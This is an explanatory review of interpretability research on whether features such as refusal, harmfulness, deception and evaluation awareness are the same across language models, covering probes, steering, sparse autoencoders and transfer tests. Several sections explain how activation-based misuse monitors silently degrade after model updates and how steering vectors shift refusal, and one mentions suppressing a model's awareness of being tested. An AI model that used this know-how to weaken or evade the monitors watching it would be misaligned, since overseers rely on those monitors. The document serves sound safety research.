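# Criteria for Calling a Safety-Relevant Feature the Same in Different AI Models

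## Features, directions and the lack of shared coordinates between models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. It turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step, and interpretability researchers study these lists to find out what the model represents. Some properties that matter for safety, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer deceptive, correspond to fairly simple patterns in the numbers. Researchers often call such a pattern "the refusal direction" or "the deception feature", as though the same one existed in many models. Whether this is justified depends on what makes a feature in one model the same as a feature in another. The answer is not obvious, because the numbers inside two separately trained models have no fixed relation to each other.

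### Activations, features and directions

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in. The list at one token after one layer is called an activation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

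A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own behaviour, that the model represents in these activations. To study harmfulness, for example, a researcher collects harmful instructions (how to build a bomb) and harmless ones (how to bake bread); *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. She runs both groups through the model, records the activation for each instruction at one layer and one token position, and averages each group separately. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a vector, called a direction, which has as many numbers as an activation and points from the harmless group to the harmful one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions as the first of three "speculative claims"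 about neural networks, and most later work on safety-relevant features assumes it.

One of a direction's two uses is as a probe, which scores new activations. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products (the dot product). The score is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, with a threshold somewhere between. Probes take very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work on probes informed the misuse monitors that Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

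The other use is steering, which changes the model's behaviour while it runs. In the form that Sadeghi and Becker use, an activation h becomes

h + a‖h‖w

where w is the direction scaled to length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and a sets the strength. A positive a pushes the activation towards the harmful side, a negative one towards the harmless side, and every later layer then works with the altered list.

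The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best one for steering a model. The mean difference ignores how widely examples scatter within each group, and correcting for that scatter improves a probe a lot. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions, from the corrected kind to the plain mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores above a random example without it, so 50% is guessing. The best probes reached 96–98% and the plain mean difference 60–89%. For truthfulness, however, the mean difference was better for steering, and the best probe moved behaviour only 21–64% as much at the same side effect on unrelated text. So even within one model, "the harmfulness direction" depends on the method used to find it.

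Probes and steering vectors of this kind start from a property that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use a common version:

a = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_lat)), x̂ = W_dec a + b

The encoder W_enc turns the activation x into one score per dictionary entry. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and zeroes the rest. The decoder W_dec then adds up the directions of those k entries, each weighted by its score, and training makes the sum x̂ as close to x as possible (b and b_lat are learned offsets). Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and its own score on every text. Latents have no names at first, so a person or, more often,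 another language model has to read the texts on which a latent scores highest and write a description, such as "requests for help with a crime".

The universality hypothesis is that features found in one network will also appear in others. Olah and colleagues stated it for image-recognition networks after seeing neurons that respond to curves in four different architectures. They imagined that, if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of visual features, but they called their own evidence anecdotal. They also warned that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to nearly the same pictures and still be different features. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the idea to language models, where components that attend to the previous token seem to form repeatedly. Results since then are mixed.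 *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that only 1–5% of individual neurons recur across GPT-2 models with different random starting points, but that SAE features are much more similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), another review, finds support for a weak form of the hypothesis and none for the strong one.

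### Why vectors from two models cannot be compared directly

A researcher who has extracted a harmfulness direction from each of two models would naturally compare them using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Often she can't compute it because the models' activations contain different numbers of values. In the models that Bakker and Louizos (2026) used for safety monitoring in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, activations have between 2,048 and 4,096 values, and the dot product of a 2,048-value vector and a 4,096-value vector is not defined. Activations also differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker found that within a group of similar texts, the average variance per value is about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in a Gemma model.

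Two models of the same width don't necessarily share coordinates. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that anyone can rotate a transformer's whole activation space without changing what the model does. To do this, one applies a rotation Q to the starting vector of every token, adjusts every weight matrix that writes into the residual stream so that its output is rotated too, and adjusts every matrix that reads from the stream so that it first undoes the rotation. A reading matrix W becomes WQᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity, applying WQᵀ to the rotated activation Qx gives Wx, as before. The model also rescales each activation to a standard length between layers, but the rotation doesn't affect this step because it preserves lengths.

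Two dimensions are enough to see what follows. Let model A have activations of just two numbers, and let its next layer compute a refusal score by taking the dot product with the weights (2, 1). Model B is model A after a quarter turn, which sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x). (The rescaling step is left out to keep the numbers whole.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation, harmful requests | (5, 1) | (−1, 5) |
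| Average activation, harmless requests | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Weights of the next layer | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Refusal score, harmful requests | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal score, harmless requests | 3 | 3 |
| Harmfulness direction | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |

The two models behave identically on every input. Their harmfulness directions stand at right angles, with a cosine of 0.

Scaled to length 1, A's direction is (1, 0). Used as a probe in model A, it gives 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. In model B it gives −1 for both, so it cannot distinguish them. Steering with the copied vector has the opposite of its intended effect. In A, subtracting (4, 0) from the harmful average gives (1, 1), the harmless average, and the refusal score falls from 11 to 3. In B, the same subtraction gives (−5, 5), and the score rises from 11 to 15, so an engineer who copied the vector to reduce B's refusals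 would increase them. Applying the same quarter turn to A's vector first gives (0, 4), and subtracting that in B lowers the score from 11 to 3, as in A. This is why most serious comparisons begin by estimating a map between the two models.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into every matrix of a transformer they had trained at Anthropic. This changed the model's prediction error by much less than the error varies between two training runs with different random seeds.

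Separately trained models are not exact rotations of each other, but the argument does not require them to be. It shows that a raw cosine cannot establish whether two models' features are the same. The cosine can be 0 even when the features are identical, as in the table. A cosine of 1 doesn't establish sameness either, because some rotation carries any given direction onto any other, and a harmfulness direction in model B could line up with a sentiment direction in model A by accident.

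This argument has practical limits, because training favours some coordinates over others. In a typical layer of their model, with 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 that took on extreme values. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, adds that many current models multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. Such a model can be rotated freely only after those factors are folded into the neighbouring matrices. Otherwise, only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs leave the model's function unchanged. The quarter turn above does just that, so the example still holds. Even with this restriction, coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same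 function. Sweeney reordered and sign-flipped models' coordinates and transformed their steering vectors to match. The vectors' effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, although the ten largest coordinates of the old and new vectors had no positions in common.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint are the exception, because they start out with the same coordinates. Sweeney found that 96–100% of coordinates kept their positions among descendants of the same base model in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. Direct comparison between such models is meaningful, although it is less reliable than those percentages suggest.

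### What depends on a verdict of sameness

People usually call two features the same to avoid repeating work, which for SAEs is labelling. Ognev and colleagues note that researchers currently train a dictionary and describe its latents from scratch for every model. A published suite of dictionaries can contain millions of latents. If a latent in the new model is the same as one in the old model, researchers can reuse the old description.

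Reusing a monitor across models saves more work but is also riskier. A probe is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that applies a fixed policy to one specific model and needs access to that model's activations. The paper lists transfer to other deployed systems as an open problem. Steering vectors are specific to their models in the same way.

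Safety arguments depend less visibly on a feature being the same in different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test in which researchers inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is probably being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section with the same heading as this test. Anyone who applies a conclusion from the older model's test to the newer model assumes that the researchers inhibited the same thing in both.

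Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much a probe's performance suffers when a feature is wrongly assumed to be the same after an update. He trained probes on two open models, for harmfulness and three other properties, froze them, and then updated the models in ways that companies routinely do. Storing the weights at lower precision did little damage, but after fine-tuning, the frozen probe's AUROC dropped by at least 5 points in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. The harmfulness probe's AUROC dropped by that much in 36% of cases across all updates. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful requests in the median case. These updates were all within a single lineage, where assuming that features stay the same looks safest. A degraded probe still produces a score for every request, so the operator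 sees nothing wrong until someone tests it again on labelled data.

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models' activations recovered a median of 98% of the performance lost after the update. The information was still there, but the direction that carried it had moved. The feature is therefore the same in the sense that both models represent harmfulness, but not in the sense that the old monitor will work on the updated model.

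Wrongly concluding that a feature differs between two models mostly wastes labour. A team that compares raw vectors, gets a cosine near 0 and discards the old probe must collect labelled activations on the new model, choose a layer, and fit and validate a new probe. Bakker and Louizos show that much of this work can be unnecessary. They described each text by how far its activation lies from those of a shared set of texts, which avoids comparing the models' coordinates directly, and then applied probes from one model to others without new labels. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance performance of a probe trained on the model itself. On their two safety datasets, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 83.6% against 87.5% for the model's own probe (Toxic-chat), and 86.4% against 94.9% (BeaverTails). A loss of 8.5 points may be too much for a monitor in production,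 but a probe for an unrelated feature would have scored around 50%.

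## Stating which kind of sameness is claimed

Researchers use "the same feature" to make at least six different claims, which need different tests and matter for different uses. Whether the models that Duan updated kept the same harmfulness feature depends on which claim is meant.

| Claim | Test | Use that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the same texts | On texts that both models read, the two features' activations correlate far better than those of random pairs | Reusing a label |
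| Same relations to other features | A set of paired features has a similar arrangement in both models, compared with shuffled pairs | Moving many features to a new model with one map |
| Readable by a transferred probe | Model A's probe, mapped into model B, keeps a stated share of the above-chance performance of B's own probe | Reusing a monitor |
| Same effect under steering | A's direction, mapped into B, has a stated share of the effect of B's own direction, at an equal side effect | Reusing an intervention |
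| Same mechanism | The same steps produce and use the feature in both models, and removing them does the same damage | A safety argument about untested situations |
| Common ancestor | The two models' weights match beyond chance, and their ancestor already had the feature | Comparing raw vectors |

A label only describes when a feature is active, so an engineer who wants to reuse one model's label in another only needs to show that the two features are active on the same texts. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared latents on 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of ordinary web text, but a latent for requests to build a bomb may not be active once in a sample of that size. The texts should include such requests as well as near misses, such as a news report about bomb disposal, because otherwise a latent for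 explosives in general will pass as the same feature.

A safety conclusion from Anthropic's evaluation-awareness tests carries over to a newer model only if inhibiting the feature has the same effect in both models. If the conclusion also covers situations that nobody can stage in a test, the same mechanism must produce that effect in both, because different mechanisms can produce the same results on every tested input but different results on a new one.

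Common ancestry is rarely useful by itself, but it affects how much evidence several models provide. Finding that refusal looks alike in five fine-tunes of one checkpoint is closer to one observation than to five.

### Cases where one claim holds and another fails

Lan and colleagues paired each latent in one model with the latent in another model whose activations correlated with it most, then used two measures to test whether the paired latents' directions were arranged similarly. SVCCA finds combinations of coordinates in each model that correlate across the pairs, and averages the best correlations. RSA lists the distances between all the directions within each model and correlates the two lists. For middle layers of two Gemma models, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both are far above chance, but the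 RSA score is still low, so whether the relations count as the same depends on which ones are measured. The scores cover only a minority of latents, because filtering typically left about 20% of the pairs.

Features in two models can activate on similar texts without having similar relations to the other features in their own model. Lan and colleagues report that a set of feature pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Bad matching may explain some of this gap. In one comparison of two Pythia models, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.35 after the researchers dropped latents that shared a partner.

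Reading and steering can come apart too. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on neutral text, and carried over both probes and steering directions. They scored a transferred probe by

(AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the model's own probe − 0.5)

so a transferred probe at 0.86 scores 0.8 where the model's own probe reaches 0.95. For steering they divided the transferred direction's effect by that of the model's own. The probes kept 81–91% of performance, while the steering directions kept a smaller share than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is a tendency and no more. Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand to call a score of 0.8 or more strong sharing and a score below 0.5 weak sharing, and by that rule nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive.

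Shared ancestry is independent of the other kinds of sameness. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) test for it without running the models. They take the embedding vectors of the tokens that two models share, find the rotation that best aligns them, and measure how close that rotation is to a reordering of coordinates. The rotation should be random for unrelated models, so they can calculate a p-value. They also trained four small models from two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched, but models trained on the same data from different seeds did not, however similar training had made them in other ways.

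The test concerns whole models, so claiming that two models inherited a particular feature also requires finding that feature in their ancestor. Two fine-tunes may each have acquired it after they separated. Refusal is a plausible example, since companies usually add it after pretraining.

### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis from the previous section has a strong and a weak form. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. (A circuit is a set of connected features and the weights between them.) Weak universality is the claim that models follow common principles, but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

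To decide between the two, they trained small networks on tasks simple enough to reverse-engineer completely. One was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours. The network turns each number a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number. Carrying out the rotations for a and b one after the other adds their angles. The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

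2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is correct. Any k from 1 to 112 works, and a network can use several at once and add up the scores. The other tasks replace addition with operations such as combining two permutations, and the rotations with larger matrices.

Every network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, across seven tasks and two architectures, used this algorithm, but the matrices varied with the random seed. In 50 runs on permutations of five objects, six sets of matrices were useful. The networks learned two of these sets most often, three less often and one never, and the number of sets each network learned also varied. Chughtai and colleagues count this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. In the table's terms, the networks share a mechanism but not their features, because a direction for k = 5 has no counterpart in a network that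 uses only k = 12 and k = 40.

Whether two networks share a mechanism also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* cites modular addition as a task on which networks with different starting weights develop qualitatively different circuits. Researchers call two of these solutions "clocks" and "pizzas". According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), earlier work attributed clocks to transformers that learn where to attend and pizzas to transformers whose attention is fixed and uniform. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, despite their low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders. Both descriptions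 can be correct. The relevant level for a safety argument is the one at which the planned intervention acts. If engineers plan to remove particular neurons, knowing that two models share an abstract algorithm doesn't help them.

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) splits universality in language models into three questions and gets different answers. The study compares two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 programming constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For each construct, such as the for loop, Wilam ran one set of prompts that use it and another in which its keyword appears only in a string, a comment or a variable name. Wilam then measured what share of the neurons active throughout the first set were not active throughout the second.

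- *What* receives dedicated neurons is partly shared. The two models' rankings of constructs correlate at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, so one ranking accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other.
- *Where* they sit differs. The dedicated share peaks around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek, for both languages.
- *How* they build up differs too. For six simple Python constructs, including import and break, Qwen has a burst of active neurons at layers 2–3, while DeepSeek has almost none before layers 10–12.

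Wilam concludes that universality holds for content and fails for computational organisation. This distinction is useful, but the shared content is a weaker kind of sameness than "universality" suggests, because two models can both dedicate many neurons to `import` without having matching directions for it. With only two models, it's also impossible to tell whether data, architecture or chance causes the differences. Wilam tested the effect of removing neurons only for Python in Qwen, where four of the seven constructs reported passed clearly. It is safer to conclude that a probe trained at layer 18 of one model may belong at a quite different depth in another.

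Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make a stronger claim about features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, that the features can be recovered from the sum, and that the inputs are varied enough. They prove that the dictionary is then essentially unique. No other dictionary describes every activation exactly with fewer features per input, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. They also trained SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This suggests that many features belong to the model and are not by-products of the extraction method. These results do not establish strong universality, because the proof concerns one model at a time, and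 two models could each have a unique dictionary but have few features in common.

### Similarity above a threshold is not identity

Suppose that researchers have mapped the refusal directions of models A, B and C into a common space, and that they call two directions the same if their cosine is at least 0.8. A and B have a cosine of exactly 0.8, and so do B and C. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. If A and C lie on opposite sides of B, the angle between them is about 74°, and their cosine is

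2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28

Under the researchers' rule, A is the same as B and B is the same as C, but A is not the same as C. This can happen because the rule requires only similarity above a threshold, which is not transitive. Identity is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

The worst case is 0.28. If A and C deviate from B in unrelated ways, which seems more likely in a space with thousands of dimensions, their cosine is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, still below the threshold. The cosine can fall further in longer chains. If a fourth model is 37° from C, its cosine with A can be −0.35. Correlations follow the same arithmetic, so two latents that each correlate at 0.6 with a third can correlate at −0.28 with each other.

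A claim about "the refusal direction" in ten models, for example, covers 45 pairs of models. A team that compares one reference model with the other nine has checked only nine pairs, and the models in the other 36 could be much less alike. If every model's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the reference direction, all pairs must exceed 0.8. Otherwise the team has to measure all 45 pairs and report the lowest similarity, or claim only that the nine models resemble the reference. Transfer scores require two tests per pair, because a probe may transfer well from A to B and poorly from B to A.

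Zhang and Goldstein applied their test for common ancestry to 25 models and found the results transitive, meaning that whenever the test linked A to B and B to C, it also linked A to C. On a benchmark of known relationships, they could move the p-value threshold from 0.001 to 10 to the power of −125,105 without changing any classification. A cosine between two features has no natural cut-off, so researchers have to choose one and defend it.

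### Kinds as clusters of properties

There may be no single property that makes two features the same. Chemical elements do have such a property, since every atom with 17 protons is chlorine, but biologists have not found one for species. *Cell types as species* (Doyle, 2022) cites a count of 34 competing species concepts and describes an alternative, which treats species (and perhaps cell types) as homeostatic property clusters. These are sets of characteristics that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism, although no member needs to have them all.

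By this standard, refusal features in two language models are of one kind if both have most of the properties in the table and something explains why. For two fine-tunes of one checkpoint, the explanation could be inherited weights. For unrelated models, it would have to be something like similar training text and similar tasks. Without any explanation, the shared properties might be a coincidence of the test set.

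On the cluster view, we should also expect borderline cases. When one species splits into two, the populations may come to look different before they stop interbreeding, or the other way round. Doyle calls the stage between these changes a "gray zone", where biologists who go by appearance count a different number of species from those who go by interbreeding. They may still agree on what a species is and differ only over the criteria for recognising one. A feature is in a similar position if its probe transfers well between models but its steering direction transfers badly, and further argument about the word "same" will not settle whether the models share that feature.

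A cluster can also turn out not to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of jade, a single name for two distinct minerals. "The deception feature" would be like jade if it tracked lying in one model and role-play in another. A test set in which lying and role-play always occur together would not reveal the difference.

### Whether "same" adds anything to a transfer test

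A sceptic can object that the word "same" adds nothing. An engineer who has measured how much performance a probe loses in transfer, as Bakker and Louizos did, can decide whether the loss is acceptable, and calling the feature "the same" in both models gives her no further measurement. Sadeghi and Becker similarly say that their own scores test only what a direction does in the second model, not whether the two representations are identical.

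John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" supports part of the objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, this view holds that there are countless legitimate ways to sort the world, depending on one's interests. For example, calla lilies are lilies in everyday speech but do not belong to the botanical lily genus. Similarly, two features could be the same for labelling and different for steering, with no further fact about which answer is right. However, Dupré thinks many of these groupings are real rather than arbitrary.

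The main reply to the sceptic is that sameness lets researchers make predictions about untested cases. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, realists value natural kinds because categories that track actual similarities support sound inferences. A chemist who has identified a sample as zinc can predict its melting point without melting it. Similarly, if two models share a refusal feature in a comparably rich sense, and a certain kind of prompt suppresses it in one, researchers can expect such prompts to suppress it in the other. A transfer score, taken strictly, covers only the texts and steering strengths tested. Safety arguments have to go beyond those, since the most dangerous situations are often the hardest to recreate.

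The reply is right in principle, but how useful it is depends on how well the properties in the table predict one another. So far they do so only loosely. Features with correlated activations can have dissimilar relations, a probe can transfer well while steering is weaker, and a monitor can fail even when the models share ancestry. Researchers could measure the value of a sameness verdict directly by scoring several hundred features in two models on every test but one, then checking whether the combined result predicts the remaining test better than the single most relevant score does. If it doesn't, the sceptic is right for practical purposes. Meanwhile, a researcher who writes "the same feature" should say which untested cases she expects to turn out alike, so that others can check.

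## Extracting the feature reliably within each model

Suppose a researcher extracts a deception direction from model A twice, using different prompts, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Only one of them resembles the direction she found in model B. She can't conclude anything about B from this, because changing the prompt within A makes as much difference as changing the model. Before comparing models, she needs to measure each feature's within-model reliability, which is how similar the results are when she extracts the feature again from the same model with new texts, new prompts or a new random seed. This is easier to measure than similarity between models, because both results are in the same coordinates and she can compare them directly using cosine similarity.

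### Extraction methods

Most methods need two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. The simplest is the mean difference introduced earlier, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two sets:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

*Selective Steering* (2026) describes this difference of class means as the most established way to construct a steering vector.

The linear discriminant also corrects for the scatter within each set:

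w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same set and how much pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of Σ gives noisy coordinates less weight. Suppose the mean difference is (4, 2) and the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 16 and 1. The discriminant is then (4/16, 2/1) = (0.25, 2), which relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. It puts the two sets' average scores 2.2 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.2 for the mean difference. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.55, although they come from the same texts in the same model.

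A real activation has thousands of coordinates, and Σ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than coordinates. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. As λ grows, the discriminant approaches the direction of the mean difference, so anyone who publishes such a direction should also report λ.

A logistic probe estimates the probability that a text with activation h has the property:

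p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on the length of w. When w has more coordinates than there are training texts, infinitely many directions typically separate the two sets perfectly, and the penalty determines which one training produces. A perfect score on the training texts is therefore no evidence that training on new texts would produce a similar direction.

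To choose an SAE latent for a labelled property, Peng and colleagues try every latent with every threshold. They count a text as positive when the latent's activation reaches the threshold, and keep the combination with the highest

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. They then report F1 on texts that played no part in the choice. Without that second step, the best of 131,072 latents could look good by luck.

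A comparison between models should use the same method for every model, since a mean difference in model A and a discriminant in model B can differ for the reason in the example. A team that wants to both monitor and steer may need two directions per model, because the best direction for probing is often not the best for steering.

### Prompts, layers and token positions

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much the contrast prompts alone can change a direction for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs of prompts around identical task texts. Across ten models, two directions extracted with the same pair of prompts on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Checking reliability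 only by splitting the texts in half would therefore miss how much the direction depends on the prompts.

The choice of prompt can also change the result of a comparison between models. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models by how well each direction separated test questions from real user requests, then correlated the score with model size. Depending on the prompts, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, both within this range. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores, though four models are too few to estimate that share well. Adding more test questions barely helps. Noël calculates that ranking the models reliably would take about nine pairs of prompts if the models differ as much as published scores imply, but that no number of prompts would reach the usual standard of reliability if they differ only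 as much as Noël measured.

The choice of layer matters because early layers tend to capture syntax and local meaning, while later ones tend to capture more abstract properties, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Researchers often pick the layer where the probe scores highest. But when Noël resampled the test questions, the highest-scoring layer varied over 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst, because many layers scored almost equally well. A gap of that size between two models' best layers may therefore not reflect a real difference between the models. Fixing a range of layers in advance and reporting the result for each layer is safer.

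Token position mattered less here. Reading only the last token, instead of averaging over the prompt, gave cosines of 0.98 for the same prompts and 0.35 for different ones. Minor processing choices had a larger effect on the scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published procedure that all fit its description but differed in details such as whether blank tokens count towards the average. Differences between the versions accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor.

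### Contrast sets that capture the wrong property

A direction can be reliable and still track the wrong feature. If the harmful requests in a contrast set are longer than the harmless ones, a direction for length will separate them, even in new texts from the same source. A length direction will probably separate them in a second model too, and this will look like strong evidence that the models share a harmfulness feature.

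Noël tested the harmful and harmless instructions from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* for such shortcuts. Length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.80, and a classifier given only which words occur reached 0.993. Length is a confound because it isn't part of what makes a request harmful. The word classifier's score is less worrying than it looks, since words like "bomb" do contribute to the harmfulness of a request.

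For evaluation awareness, the usual confound is format. Benchmark questions look different from casual requests, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes trained to tell them apart get close to 100% by using the format. It corrects for this by including tests and real requests in both benchmark and casual styles, so that format no longer predicts the label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic, differing only in the words that suggest a test or real use. This removes many shortcuts, but given Noël's results, one choice of those words is still not enough.

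Without matched texts, researchers can predict the activations from format features, subtract the prediction and train the probe on what remains. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends this as a standard check but warns that it can also remove real signal.

Any list of confounds will miss some, so a probe's score also needs a baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires comparing the score with both a probe trained on randomised labels and the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the sets. Noël applied a version of the randomised-label baseline to a published evaluation-awareness probe, flipping the sign of each contrast pair at random so that the direction carried no information about evaluation. The scrambled directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score is the best over all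 layers, so a meaningless direction has many chances to score well.

Methods that don't use labels can also extract the wrong feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), most methods found the most salient property rather than the one the prompt specified.

### SAE latents that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so an obvious way to test reliability is to retrain from different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this test,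 dictionaries of 32,768 latents for a small Pythia model shared 42%, and dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other dictionaries. Some of these latents had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description doesn't show that a latent will reappear when the SAE is retrained.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably individual latents reappeared across 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were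 smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Latents varied widely, with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of the runs and about 10% in at most 5%.

The unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the like. Removing them changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. In a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, few latents were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well. Reappearing across seeds is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned than having a description that scores well.

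Unstable latents together span nearly the same subspace in every run, so they are not pure noise. For example, one run may produce two latents at right angles in a plane, and another may produce two in the same plane but rotated by 45°. Each latent then has a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest counterpart. If a deception latent fails to reappear, a researcher can check whether the subspace around it does and, if so, make the claim about the subspace instead.

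Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an older design, which penalises large activations and sets no limit on the number of active latents. But it captured 83% of the activations' variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

### Feature splitting and the theory of atomic features

Latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas, leaving none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate in cases that a narrower latent covers. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found both in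 Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models, with more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. A latent for harmful requests could therefore stop activating on requests about bombs just because the larger dictionary has a separate latent for bombs. If model A has the small dictionary and model B the large one, this will look like a difference between the models.

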